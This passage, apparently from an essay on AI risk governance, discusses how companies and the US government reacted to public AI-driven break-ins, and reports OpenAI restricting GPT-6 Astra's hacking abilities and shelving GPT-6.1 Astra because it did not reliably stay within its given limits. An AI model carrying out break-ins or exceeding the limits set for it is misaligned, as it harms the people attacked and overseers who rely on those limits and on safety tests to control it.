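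The incidents probably also raised the companies' own estimates of the danger, but the companies, like the US government that year, were reacting to what AI systems had done, not to a new forecast. Unlike the managers in Vaughan's account, they did not treat the break-ins as normal. However, the harm was public, and investigators and politicians were already asking questions. A near miss known only inside a company would be a harder test of whether it would respond the same way.

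OpenAI's own risk assessments led it to take some precautions. It restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's most powerful hacking abilities after concluding that the model had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, though it still released the model in September. It later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Both assessments concerned a particular model and a decision the company was about to make. A developer that relies on such tests to hold models back could also release one it should have withheld if the tests wrongly indicated that it was safe.
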